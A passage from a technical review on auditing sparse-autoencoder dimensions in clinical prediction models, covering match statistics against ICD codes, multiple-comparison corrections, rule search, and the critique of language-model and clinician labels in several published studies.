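|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension fires | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Dimension silent | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Five measures summarise the table:

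- Precision = 400/500 = 0.80
- Recall = 400/800 = 0.50
- Lift = 0.80/0.08 = 10
- F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50/(0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62
- Odds ratio = (400 × 9,100)/(100 × 400) = 91

Precision is the share of patients with the code among those on whom the dimension fires. It leaves out the 400 patients with N18 on whom the dimension doesn't fire. Recall is the share of patients with the code on whom the dimension fires, so it isn't affected by the 100 false positives. Lift is precision divided by the code's overall frequency. N18's frequency is 8%, so its lift can't exceed 12.5, but lift could reach 1,000 for a code that one patient in 1,000 has. Lift is therefore a poor measure for comparing common codes with rare ones.

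F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, but it doesn't show which one is the problem, because swapping their values gives the same 0.62. The odds ratio compares the odds of having N18 when the dimension fires (4 to 1) with the odds when it doesn't (about 1 to 23). The result, 91, can suggest a near-perfect match even though the dimension misses half the patients with N18. Accuracy is even less useful, because it is 95% here and would still be 92% for a dimension that never fired.

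Two other imaginary dimensions show how badly a single measure can mislead. The AUROC in the last row uses only whether the dimension fires.

| | Worked example | Narrow dimension | Broad dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on | 500 | 40 | 3,800 |
| Of whom have N18 | 400 | 38 | 760 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Lift | 10 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
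| Odds ratio | 91 | 229 | 39 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Sorting by odds ratio or lift puts the narrow dimension first, while sorting by AUROC puts the broad one first. The narrow dimension might track a rare complication of kidney disease, and the broad one might track old age. Labeling either one "chronic kidney disease" would be a mistake, which an auditor can catch by looking at precision and recall together. High precision with low recall suggests that a dimension tracks a subgroup of the patients with the code, while low precision with high recall suggests that it tracks something wider that most of them share.

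Precision also depends on how common the code is among the patients. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have N18, a dimension with the same recall and false alarm rate would have a precision of 0.32. Its lift would rise to 32, and its odds ratio would stay at 91. An auditor comparing two hospitals therefore also has to report how common the code is at each.

All these measures count patients as having the disease if and only if they have the code. If reviewers read the charts of the 100 apparent false alarms and find chronic kidney disease in 60 of them, and the existing N18 codes are correct, the true precision is 460/500, or 0.92. But if 5% of the 9,100 patients with neither the code nor any firing also have the disease, the dimension has missed another 455 cases, and recall drops from 0.50 to 460/1,315, or 0.35. Reviewing only the false alarms would make the dimension look better than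 it is, so the auditor should sample charts from those 9,100 patients as well.

### Millions of comparisons

With 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 codes, there are 3,072,000 pairs to test. If no dimension were related to any code, testing at the usual 5% level would still produce about 154,000 significant matches. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 1.6 in 100 million and keeps the chance of even one false match below 5%.

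For a common code, this threshold is still easy to pass. A dimension that fires on 500 of the 10,000 patients would include about 40 with N18 by chance. If it includes 100, it passes easily, even though its precision is only 0.20 and its recall 0.13. For a very rare code, the threshold may be impossible to meet. If two patients have the code and the dimension fires on only those two, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 50 million, which isn't small enough to pass. Passing therefore depends as much on the number of patients as on the quality of the match, so an auditor also needs a minimum precision and recall.

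The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a looser alternative that limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* matches. If 60,000 of the 3,072,000 pairs passed, the effective threshold would be about 1 in 1,000, and the auditor should expect up to 3,000 of the accepted matches to be false. That may be acceptable for a list of candidates to investigate, but it is a poor basis for telling a hospital that its model has learned a particular disease.

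Holland and colleagues tested 4,285 dimensions from CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory histories against 141 diseases, or 604,185 pairs. Of these, 4,463 had a positive association that met the Bonferroni threshold of 8.3 in 100 million. They then tested these pairs on new patients, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In an internal test group of 3,667 patients, 69.3% of the pairs held up, compared with 74.3% among 17,224 patients at a second site. Since more pairs held up in the larger group, some of the failures in the smaller group were probably due to its size.

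The 141 diseases began one to four years after the scan, so a dimension that matches one of them predicts a later disease and may describe something quite different from it. The diseases were also chosen because the underlying models predicted them best, so an arbitrary list would probably give a smaller share of significant pairs.

Choosing the best of many dimensions also inflates its score, with or without a significance test, and the inflation is greatest for rare diseases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a code and none of the 3,072 dimensions is related to it. If the activations varied continuously and independently, the best dimension would still reach an AUROC of about 0.8 by chance. If 800 patients had the code, it would reach only about 0.54.

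For each of 16 diagnoses, Duan and colleagues chose the best of 8,192 SAE dimensions on the same recordings that they used for scoring. The average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the model's 768 coordinates. Choosing from more candidates tends to raise the best score by chance. But with about 15,000 recordings and a diagnosis present in 1% of them, the extra candidates would add only about 0.015, which is too little to explain the gap of 0.10.

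It is cleaner to choose a dimension on one set of patients and score it on another. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, did this with 8,617 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV and existing SAEs for eleven open language models. They split the notes by patient, chose the best dimension for each group of diseases on one half, and reported its AUROC on the other half. Choosing the best dimension had inflated AUROC by less than 0.009, as expected when most groups contain hundreds of notes. Splitting by patient matters because notes about the same person share diseases, phrases and often whole paragraphs.

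### How broad a code to match

The American version of the ICD divides N18 by stage, up to N18.6 for end-stage disease. Suppose 420 of the 800 patients in the worked example have N18.6, including all 400 of them on whom the dimension fires. Precision for N18.6 is still 0.80 but recall is now 0.95, so the dimension is a good match for end-stage disease but a mediocre one for chronic kidney disease as a whole. The dimension may also match a broader group of codes. If the 100 false positives are all patients with acute kidney failure (N17), precision for a group containing both codes is 1.00, although recall will be low if many other patients have acute kidney failure.

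An auditor can test every level of the code hierarchy and keep the one with the best F1 on held-out patients. This adds tests, and the most detailed codes often have too few patients to give a stable score.

Two existing systems for grouping diagnosis codes reduce the effect of coders choosing different codes for similar patients. Phecodes combine ICD codes into clinically meaningful categories for research, and Holland and colleagues used them to define the same outcomes at different hospitals. The Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR), from a US federal health agency, can place one code in several categories. Neither system can recover a disease that nobody coded, as Holland and colleagues note, and a patient whose disease went uncoded before the scan can look like a new case afterwards.

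Vaidyanathan and colleagues grouped diagnoses much more coarsely, into the 17 chapters of the older ICD-9, such as diseases of the circulatory system, because they doubted that a language model's hidden states would separate thousands of detailed codes. To avoid codes that staff copy forward from earlier visits or add for billing, they used only the main code of each note. A single dimension, at its best layer, reached a held-out AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92 in the five Qwen models and between 0.70 and 0.90 in the six Gemma models. A logistic regression on all the coordinates averaged between 0.90 and 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

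So one dimension can carry most of what a linear classifier finds about a chapter, but chapters are broad. The circulatory chapter contains heart failure, stroke and varicose veins, so an auditor can't learn much from a chapter match about whether a mortality model relies on heart failure. Using only the main code creates errors too, since a patient with severe kidney disease who comes in with pneumonia counts only as respiratory. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also capped each chapter at 1,000 notes. Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common a chapter is, so any precision computed on such a balanced sample would be wrong for a real hospital.

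### Codes that the model has already seen

If N18 is one of the model's input tokens, a dimension that matches N18 may be detecting only that token. The match is real, but it mostly repeats the input. The UK Biobank model of Antal and colleagues has this problem throughout, because the three-character codes that describe its dimensions are also its inputs. It also affects the input layer of FlatASCEND, where Sainsbury and colleagues found that nearly half the dimensions fire on a single token type.

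Matching a dimension to a code is a harder test when the model never receives that code, because the dimension has to draw on other parts of the record, such as creatinine results and dialysis orders. For a model that does receive diagnoses, an auditor can set up a similar test by deleting N18 from the records of the 400 patients and rerunning the model. If the dimension still activates for most of those patients, it responds to more than the code.

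Coders work from the notes, so even when the codes are kept out of the input, a dimension may match a code just by detecting the name of the disease. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten dimensions with the highest AUROC for each chapter, all of which fire on full notes from that chapter, and tested them on other texts. In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 fired on notes from a neighbouring chapter. Almost none fired on sentences about geography, sport or food.

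This is good evidence against simple name-spotting, but the dimensions could still be tracking departmental writing style. The chapters roughly follow hospital departments, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, and departments may have their own templates and phrasing. A dimension that responds to the style of a cardiology note would pass all of these tests. Comparing notes from two departments about patients with the same disease would better distinguish the effect of the disease from that of writing style.

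An input can reveal a label that the model never received. Antal and colleagues did not label self-reported diagnoses in their model's input, yet the dimension for the placeholder date of 1 July fires almost only on those diagnoses. The dimension matches the held-out self-report label even though it represents only a date.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, is the study closest to a held-out test for coded hospital records. It applies SAEs to a transformer trained on streams of clinical events from MIMIC-IV, and finds that the activations align with held-out ICD phenotypes. It also uses a language model to describe the dimensions, and concludes from the descriptions that the clinical model groups conditions differently from the ICD. The prevalence of conditions affects how the dimensions are organised, and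 some single dimensions may match known syndromes. Transplanting activations from one run of the model into another suggests that these syndrome dimensions combine simpler ones from earlier layers.

The two findings are compatible. Metabolic syndrome, for example, involves obesity, high blood sugar and high blood pressure, and the ICD puts high blood pressure in a different chapter from the other two. A dimension for the syndrome could be associated with the codes for all three, and so with codes in different chapters, even though the American version of the ICD also has a code for the syndrome itself. The claim about different groupings is weaker, though, because it relies on a language model's descriptions, while an auditor can count the matches between dimensions and phenotypes.

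### Rules that combine codes

A list of single-code matches poorly describes a dimension that fires on a combination of codes. Suppose a dimension fires on exactly the 300 patients who have both chronic kidney disease (N18) and heart failure (I50). Its precision for N18 is 1.00 and its recall is 0.38, so someone reading the list would take it for a detector of some unknown subgroup of kidney patients. The rule "N18 and I50" matches exactly the patients it fires on.

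One UK Biobank dimension works this way. Reflux disease (K21) accounts for 98.6% of its total activation, but the dimension fires on only 31.0% of reflux diagnoses. The rule "the code is K21 and the patient also has K29 (gastritis or duodenitis)" predicts its firing in held-out participants with a score of 0.988 out of 1.

Antal and colleagues found such rules with an automatic search. The rules combined simple conditions on the current code and its ICD chapter, the month or year, the source of the record, the participant's sex and age, the position in the history, and the presence of other diagnoses before or after. A rule could join up to three conditions with "and", and up to three such groups with "or". The search penalised long rules. It built candidates on 70% of the participants, selected one using another 10%, and scored the chosen rule on the remaining 20%.

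The score is a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient. Here the rule tries to predict whether the dimension fires. With *TP* for correct predictions that it fires, *TN* for correct predictions that it is silent, and *FP* and *FN* for the two kinds of error, the ordinary coefficient is:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect rule scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The rule "the patient has N18" in the worked example scores 0.61. Antal and colleagues also give stronger firings more weight, by dividing each activation by the dimension's average when it fires. If the 400 firings in patients with N18 have an average weight of 1.15 and the other 100 have an average of 0.4, *TP* becomes 460 and *FN* becomes 40, and the score rises to 0.68. This weighting is sensible if weak firings are mostly noise, but it also makes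 the rules look better. Across the 7,167 dimensions with enough data, the median score was 0.699 with the weights and 0.627 without.

The scores differ greatly by the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Median held-out score |
|---|---|
| A single event (2,037 dimensions) | 1.00 |
| An event and its date | 0.79 |
| An event and the patient's other diagnoses | 0.51 |
| An event and the timing of other diagnoses | 0.32 |

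The perfect median in the first row is the least informative result in the table, because the events are the model's own input tokens. The dimensions in that row make up 28% of the total. Even a perfect rule predicts only whether a dimension fires. The dimension may still fire more strongly for some patients with the diagnosis, and detecting this requires comparing its activation with the usual level for that diagnosis.

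The lower rows contain the rules that could reveal something the model had inferred from the history, and these rules are much less accurate. When a dimension fires rarely, the coefficient is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so 0.32 is roughly the score of a rule with both at one third. Antal and colleagues ran the same search on random directions in the hidden states and got a median of 0.22 over all kinds of rules. The two medians cover different mixtures of rules, but 0.32 is not far enough above 0.22 to be reassuring.

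A poor score means either that the dimension follows a pattern too complicated for nine conditions to describe or that it depends on something the conditions can't express. An auditor can't tell which from the score, so they should treat a rule with a score of 0.32 as a hint about where to look.

More than one rule may fit a dimension well. Antal and colleagues re-ranked the saved candidate rules for 7,056 dimensions using a slightly different weighting of the activations, and the best rule changed for 16.5% of the dimensions. The new rule was better by more than 0.05 for only 1.5%. For most of the others, two or more rules fit almost equally well, and the one an auditor sees depends on a technical choice.

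A dimension can match many codes or none. One of Holland and colleagues' dimensions, which they interpret as cirrhosis with swollen veins, was associated with 39 of the 141 later diseases, including kidney, lung and infectious diseases. These associations reflect what happens to people with cirrhosis, so a rule listing all 39 diseases would describe the dimension badly. Of the 4,285 dimensions, 3,888 had no significant positive association with any of the diseases.

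A dimension without a clean match can still matter for prediction. In FlatASCEND, one dimension fires on high troponin results, high white blood cell counts and electrolyte replacement. High troponin accounts for only 30% of its activations, so it would score poorly in a search for a single matching token. Yet when Sainsbury and colleagues tested the dimensions one at a time, it was the strongest predictor of death.

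### Learning the matches inside a coding model

The idea of linking SAE dimensions to diagnosis codes is older than these audits, and comes from models that assign codes to clinical notes. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, built the links into the model. Their system has a matrix with a row for each dimension and a column for each ICD code, and each entry says how strongly the dimension bears on the code. It works as follows:

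1. An SAE turns each token of the note into a few active dimensions.
2. For each code, the system multiplies a token's activations by the code's column and adds the results.
3. It converts these sums into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 over the note.
4. It averages the original token vectors with these weights, and a final layer predicts from the average whether the code applies.

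Suppose the dimension for kidney failure has an activation of 2 on the word "dialysis" and an entry of 1.5 for chronic kidney disease. The sum for that word is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the note has only two other tokens, both with sums of zero, "dialysis" gets e³/(e³ + 2), or 91%, of the attention for that code.

Wu and colleagues initialized the matrix by running each code's official description through the SAE and averaging the activations. They then trained the matrix, the SAE and the rest of the system together on notes from MIMIC-III. The dictionary had 6,088 active dimensions. In an evaluation by two medical experts, these dimensions were at least 50% more understandable than the units of an ordinary attention layer. The system predicted codes about as well as existing systems.

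The matrix appeals to auditors because it is part of the model's computation, whereas a table of co-occurrences only describes patients. A large entry shows which words the model attends to for a code, but whether those words count for or against the code depends on the final layer. The matrix's starting values also favour matches with the ICD's wording, so a dimension may have a large entry for a code partly because it fired on the code's official description before training began.

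*Beyond Label Attention* (2024), by the same three researchers, matches dimensions to codes without a matrix. It removes one dimension's contribution to a token's vector, reruns the coding model, and records which codes lose the most probability. This works only because the model's outputs are codes. A model that predicts death has one output, so an auditor can't use the same method to find out which disease a dimension represents.

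Wu and colleagues used these links to explain why existing coding models often put high attention on words such as "and". In one example, the model attended to "and" when it assigned the code for a wound infection after surgery, and the SAE showed that the hidden state of "and" contained a dimension for wounds that fail to heal. They checked many such words, and in 91% of cases the code in question was among the ten codes most closely linked to one of the word's strongly active dimensions.

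That figure is probably generous. A word can have several strongly active dimensions with ten codes each, so there are many chances of a hit. However, the other decompositions tested did worse under the same rule. The links also appear to come from the same 8,000 notes that supplied the test words. A stricter test would take the links from one set of patients and the words from another.

A later coding model, *ShifaMind* (2026), replaces learned dimensions with a fixed list of 160 clinical concepts, chosen so that each of its 50 target codes has at least one. This removes the need to match dimensions to codes, but the model can't reveal a pattern missing from the list. When choosing the 50 codes, its developers dropped three common ones, two for where an injury happened and one for contact with COVID-19, because discharge notes rarely contain reliable evidence for them. An auditor of a model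 that reads only notes should expect to find no dimension that matches such codes, however good the dictionary is.

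## Naming a dimension and reading it clinically

Diagnosis codes rarely give an auditor a usable name for a dimension. Most dimensions match no code well, and one that matches N18, the ICD-10 code for chronic kidney disease, may track dialysis, a high creatinine result or a referral to a kidney specialist. To choose between these readings, the auditor has to look at records on which the dimension is active, write a short description, and test it on other records. The description must be specific enough to predict where the dimension will be active, so that those records can show it to be wrong.

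### From examples to a name

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the examples on which the dimension fires most strongly.
2. Add examples of middling and weak firing, and near misses, which resemble the others but leave the dimension silent.
3. Have a language model or a clinician draft a description of a sentence or so.
4. Give the description to a different reader, who uses it to predict which new records will make the dimension fire.

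Many audits skip the second step, which makes their names less accurate. If a dimension fires on 5,000 tokens, the ten strongest are only 0.2% of them. Those ten might all mention dialysis, while the middling ones mention high creatinine and the weakest a low-salt diet. The name "dialysis" would then be too narrow. Near misses can show that a name is too broad. For example, if a dimension doesn't fire on "chronic kidney disease, not on dialysis", then "kidney disease" is too broad a name for it.

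Work on general text offers workable methods for naming a dimension. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model drafts the description from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the remaining range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by the dimension's strongest activation in each, with a separate bin for documents where it doesn't fire, and samples from all the bins. A language model writes a description of at most 20 words, then guesses the bin of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and actual bins. This is a harder test than predicting only whether the dimension fires, because the description also has to account for how strongly it fires.

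### Testing a name on new records

The test also needs near misses. Suppose a dimension fires only on mentions of dialysis, but the auditor has named it "kidney disease". A second reader gets the name and 100 new passages, 50 on which the dimension fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. The reader predicts firing for all the dialysis passages and for two random passages that mention kidney disease. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups, is (100% + 96%)/2, or 98%. The auditor then replaces the random passages with 50 about kidney disease without dialysis, and the reader predicts firing for 45 of them. Balanced accuracy drops to (100% + 10%)/2, or 55%, barely better than guessing.

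An auditor can find near misses automatically by taking passages where the dimension is inactive but another dimension with a similar decoder direction is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this method. It also uses two language models from different developers to write descriptions and test each other's, so that a model can't score well by recognising its own phrasing, although both models can still make the same medical error.

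A name can also pass a badly built test that can be solved without it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored tests for 500 dimensions from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In these tests, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. The software cut each passage where the dimension fired to 17 tokens, with the most strongly activating token in ninth place, and placed the marks in the other passages at random. A simple rule that ignored the description reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models given the description reached 0.838. Anyone who cuts clinical notes into windows around the most strongly activating token will create the same giveaway, unless they cut the passages where the dimension doesn't fire in the same way.

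All these tests start with passages and check whether the name fits them. An auditor should also write new passages that fit the name and run the model on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes eight dimensions whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on the usual test but which fired on none of the new passages. Three of these failures may be due to the passages, which began immediately with the text meant to trigger the dimension. The other five names probably cover more than their dimensions detect. Other dimensions in the study scored 0.6 or less but fired reliably on new passages and looked interpretable, so a poor score doesn't prove that a dimension is meaningless.

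With coded records, the auditor can edit real histories instead of inventing text. Antal and colleagues did this for several UK Biobank dimensions. One activates on appendicitis in people under 30, and edits in both directions support that name well. Moving the diagnosis to age 60 turned the dimension off in all 51 edited records, and moving older patients' diagnoses to age 20 activated it in 96.1% of 128 records.

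The name "spring asthma" fits its dimension less well. When Antal and colleagues moved asthma diagnoses that had activated the dimension to February, 74.2% still activated it. When they moved asthma diagnoses that had not activated it to April, 80.5% then did. The season clearly matters, but "asthma, more often in spring" would be a more accurate name.

For the dimension that combines reflux disease with gastritis or duodenitis, the reported result understates the effect of deleting earlier gastritis diagnoses. The deletion cut firing from 100% to 68.0% of 128 records, but only 42 of those records had an earlier gastritis diagnosis to delete. The other 86 were unchanged. Since 68.0% of 128 is 87 records, the dimension must have stopped firing in 41 of the 42 changed records.

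A dimension can fire on an ordinary text that doesn't fit its name. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search engine uses to match questions with documents, and tested the dimensions' names by using them to predict whether a dimension would fire on a given text. One dimension named "pandemic impact" fires on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" almost as strongly as a dimension for kidney disease does. It may respond to talk of impact in general. Its strongest examples may have come from papers about COVID-19, which would explain the name.

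A language model's confidence in its own description of a dimension is a rough guide at best. Antal and colleagues had a model describe each dimension from summary statistics, without showing it the automatically found rules, and rate how well the evidence supported the description. The median rule score was 0.56 for descriptions rated "plausible but uncertain", 0.77 for "well supported" and 1.00 for the highest rating. The best rules belong to dimensions that detect a single diagnosis, so the ratings may mostly separate simple dimensions from complicated ones. Antal and colleagues use the ratings to decide what to review first, which seems reasonable.

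### How CAST labels dimensions

CAST, short for Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning, is the system that Mu and Chen built to audit predictions of death within 30 days of discharge. It labels thousands of dimensions automatically, and it later uses the labels to decide which dimensions to suppress while training the risk model, so a wrong label can change the predictions. For each dimension:

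1. The software collects the ten contexts with the highest activations in the discharge notes.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes a description of one or two sentences, assigns a category such as "clinical" or "formatting artifact", and decides whether the dimension is related to death within 30 days.
3. The same model writes five formal medical search terms.
4. The software looks up these terms in a database of ICD-10-CM codes, and the model may choose codes only from the results.

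The last step guarantees that every code exists, which helps because language models sometimes generate fake ones. It can't guarantee that the results include the right code, or that any code fits. The model also receives no weak examples or near misses, and Mu and Chen report no test of whether the descriptions predict firing on new notes.

Between 48.1% and 57.7% of the dimensions received at least one code, depending on the clinical language model, the layer and the type of SAE. These figures measure coverage, not accuracy. A larger share, 71% to 80%, received the label "mortality-related". Mu and Chen trained the SAEs on general clinical encoders before fine-tuning them to predict death, so these labels reflect the labeller's medical opinion rather than the risk model's behaviour. Mu and Chen also mention in the prompt that the model under study predicts mortality, which may encourage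 the labeller to answer yes.

Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement between runs beyond chance, ranged across configurations from 0.71 to 0.75 for the mortality question and from 0.75 to 0.81 for whether a dimension is an artefact. In one configuration, all three runs gave the same answer on mortality for 87.5% of dimensions. When the runs split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is 0.875 + 0.125/3, or 0.917. About 79% of the answers were yes, so two runs with random answers in that proportion would agree 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, of the time. Kappa for this configuration is therefore (0.917 − 0.67)/0.33, or about 0.75.

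These kappa values are good, but they measure only how consistent the labeller is with itself. Each run used the same language model, the same ten contexts and the same prompt, with little randomness. A labeller that always named the first disease it saw would agree with itself perfectly and often be wrong. The values also cover only the two yes-or-no questions, and Mu and Chen give no agreement figures for the descriptions or the ICD codes, the parts a clinician would read. They acknowledge that annotation by clinicians would be a stronger check.

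### Checking the labels against their own examples

The paper gives enough detail for a small check of this kind. An appendix lists twelve of the dimensions that most affect the mortality score, each with a description and one context from the notes. Nine of them also have codes. The following five come from the same SAE.

| Dimension | Context in the notes | Meaning of the assigned codes |
|---|---|---|
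| 6730 | Temperature above 101.5, worsening pain, drainage | COPD with exacerbation (J44.1); myasthenia gravis with exacerbation (G70.01) |
| 4415 | Abdomen soft, non-tender, non-distended | Abnormal bowel sounds (R19.1) |
| 6567 | Activity status: ambulatory, independent | Other abnormalities of gait and mobility (R26.89); immobility syndrome (M62.3) |
| 3082 | Attention and concentration grossly intact | Altered mental status (R41.82); after-effects of a brain haemorrhage (I69.0) |
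| 1645 | The heading "major surgical or invasive procedure" | Surgical procedures as the cause of a complication (Y83, Y83.8) |

In the main text, dimension 6730 appears as "COPD exacerbation", a sudden worsening of chronic lung disease. The context has nothing to do with lungs and reads like standard discharge advice about when to call the doctor. The language model's description is also generic, mentioning only worsening or new symptoms. The search terms aren't public, but my best guess is that they included "exacerbation", because the two codes cover unrelated diseases and share little except that word.

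One context isn't enough to refute the name, since dimension 6730 may also fire on notes about COPD. But the name does harm here, because a clinician who reads that a COPD exacerbation raised a patient's risk will probably accept that explanation. The clinician would question it if the name were "boilerplate about when to call the doctor".

Dimensions 4415, 6567 and 3082 fire on normal findings, but their codes stand for the corresponding abnormalities. The ICD lists diseases and other problems, so it has few codes for a healthy abdomen or a patient who walks without help. A labeller that can choose only from search results will therefore tend to pick a code for the opposite of what the note records. An auditor could prevent this by recording separately whether a finding is present, absent or normal, and by letting the labeller answer that no code fits.

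Dimension 1645 fires on a section heading. Mu and Chen list section headers among the artefacts that a model may exploit, yet their table of clinical concepts includes this dimension, with a description about the presence or absence of major procedures. The prompt makes such errors likely. It requires five medical search terms for every dimension, and if a dimension detects formatting, the labeller must use the most relevant medical context visible in the examples. A dimension for line breaks in medication lists could therefore get the code for whatever disease the medicines treat. Some of the 48% to 58% of dimensions with codes presumably got them this way.

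Dimension 7643 also fires on intact attention but carries the code for altered mental status. It is the sixth mismatch, so at least six of the nine coded entries have a code that their context doesn't support. These are the most influential dimensions, not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole dictionary could be higher or lower. But a clinician would see their labels most often.

The main text leaves out some awkward cases, such as dimension 4415 (soft abdomen). The appendix table shows that this dimension raises the mortality score more than any dimension in the main text's table of top concepts, yet the main table omits it. Dimension 7211 also appears under different SAEs in the two tables, with different effects, which looks like a mix-up. Such errors are easy to make with thousands of numbered dimensions, and an auditor should print the contexts next to every name so readers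 can catch them.

For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the hospital's codes instead of written descriptions. This removes the language model's errors but keeps the coders' mistakes, and it can't name anything that has no ICD code.

### Disease, severity, treatment and care setting

A clinician can read too much into a dimension's name even when it fits the examples. In FlatASCEND, Sainsbury and colleagues described five dimensions from layer 6, chosen for how strongly they concentrate on one category of event. The researchers present these five as illustrations and caution against relying on single dimensions, because most did not reappear when they retrained the SAE.

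| Dimension | Fires mainly on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 2187 | High troponin, high white cell count, electrolyte replacement | Whether the patient has a heart attack, sepsis or something else |
| 658 | High white cell count, with antibiotics, fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure | Whether anyone confirmed an infection |
| 696 | Benzodiazepines, opioids, propofol | Which illness made sedation necessary |
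| 60 | Warfarin (84%), other anticoagulants, INR tests | Why the patient takes warfarin |
| 31 | Sodium in the middle fifth of results | Whether the dimension reflects anything beyond that result |

Sainsbury and colleagues call dimension 2187 "elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (a high white cell count). Troponin rises in a heart attack, but also in sepsis, kidney failure and a blood clot in the lung. White cells rise with infection, steroids or physical stress. The dimension's tokens also include electrolyte replacement, a treatment many hospitals give by protocol. Together, the tokens suggest a very sick patient without identifying a disease. The dimension strongly predicts death, which fits severe illness in general at least as well as it fits heart disease.

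The word "with" in the name also needs its own evidence. The dimension fires on one token at a time, and a list of its most common tokens doesn't show that the same patients had both results. It might fire on high troponin in some patients and on high white cell counts in others. To test the combination, an auditor would compare how often the dimension fires on high troponin results in patients with and without a high white cell count. The name of dimension 658, "leukocytosis with antibiotic use", needs the same kind of test.

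Dimension 696 is about treatment and, indirectly, the care setting. "Sedation in intensive care" is a sensible name given its three drugs, but doctors also give benzodiazepines for alcohol withdrawal and seizures, and opioids for pain after surgery. The dimension tracks the drug if it fires on a benzodiazepine given on an ordinary ward, and the intensive-care setting if it fires only when propofol or a ventilator appears nearby in the record. Neither result would make it a concept for respiratory failure, even though many sedated patients have it.

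The best name for dimension 60 is the plain one, "warfarin", after the drug that prevents blood clots. The warfarin token accounts for 84% of the dimension's activations, so it may be little more than a detector for the drug. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that it represents warfarin use as a clinical concept, because the remaining activations fall on related drugs and on INR, the blood test for monitoring warfarin. That is possible, but some of these activations may be weak ones that the TopK rule forced. "Atrial fibrillation" would be an even worse name, because people also take warfarin for leg clots and mechanical heart valves.

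These distinctions affect what an auditor tells a hospital. A risk score should rise with severity, but one that rises with sedation may be responding to a decision staff have already made. That score could change if the hospital changed its sedation policy, even if its patients stayed the same.

### What clinicians' ratings establish

One remedy is to have clinicians review the names, as Yeo and colleagues did for their intensive-care dimensions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written a label of two to six words and a short description for each dimension. Its input was the three variables with the most weight, how often the dimension fired, and the actual measurements from up to 20 example stays.

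The labeller's input also included the odds ratio for death and whether each example patient had died. This is a mistake if the labels will later be used to show that the model's high-risk dimensions make clinical sense. Two of the dimensions concern ventilated patients. The one with an odds ratio of 4.85 is named "Mechanical Ventilation with Respiratory Failure", and the one with an odds ratio of 0.16 is named "Effective Mechanical Ventilation with Adequate Oxygenation". The second group does have lower oxygen settings and good saturation, but the outcomes could also have influenced how grim or reassuring each name sounds. Repeating the labelling with the outcomes hidden would be easy and would show how many names change.

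Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40. No label received a 1, and 94 of the 120 ratings were 4 or 5. Six labels got a 2 from at least one clinician. The clinicians commonly complained that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock, and that the examples for a "protective" label showed patients with mixed clinical courses.

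The clinicians agreed only modestly on which labels were better (weighted kappa between pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.47), partly because most ratings were high, so there was little variation to agree about. A more serious limitation is that the clinicians saw the same variables, odds ratios and strongest examples as the language model. They could judge whether a label reasonably summarized that material, but they weren't shown near misses or asked to predict whether the dimension would fire for new patients. Yeo and colleagues also didn't test deliberately wrong labels, so it is hard to know how far below 4 a bad label would score.

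In Yeo and colleagues' experiment with an ordinary SAE, the ten strongest dimensions for one patient, all of which fire on every patient, had labels that included both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". The researchers think each label described what the patients with the strongest activations had in common rather than what made the dimension fire. A clinician who saw only those patients might have accepted each label, and the contradiction became visible only because the labels were applied to the same patient.

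Names also influence how people judge an explanation of a whole prediction. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write two short explanations for each of 50 patients, one using the five most important dimensions with their labels and the other using the most important single measurements. They selected the measurements with integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring each input's influence on a prediction. A second language model, GPT-4o, then chose the explanation with the better reasoning in terms of clinical concepts. It preferred the one based on labelled dimensions in 33 cases and the one based on measurements in 15, with two ties. By majority vote, the four clinicians preferred the labelled dimensions 39 to 4, with seven ties.

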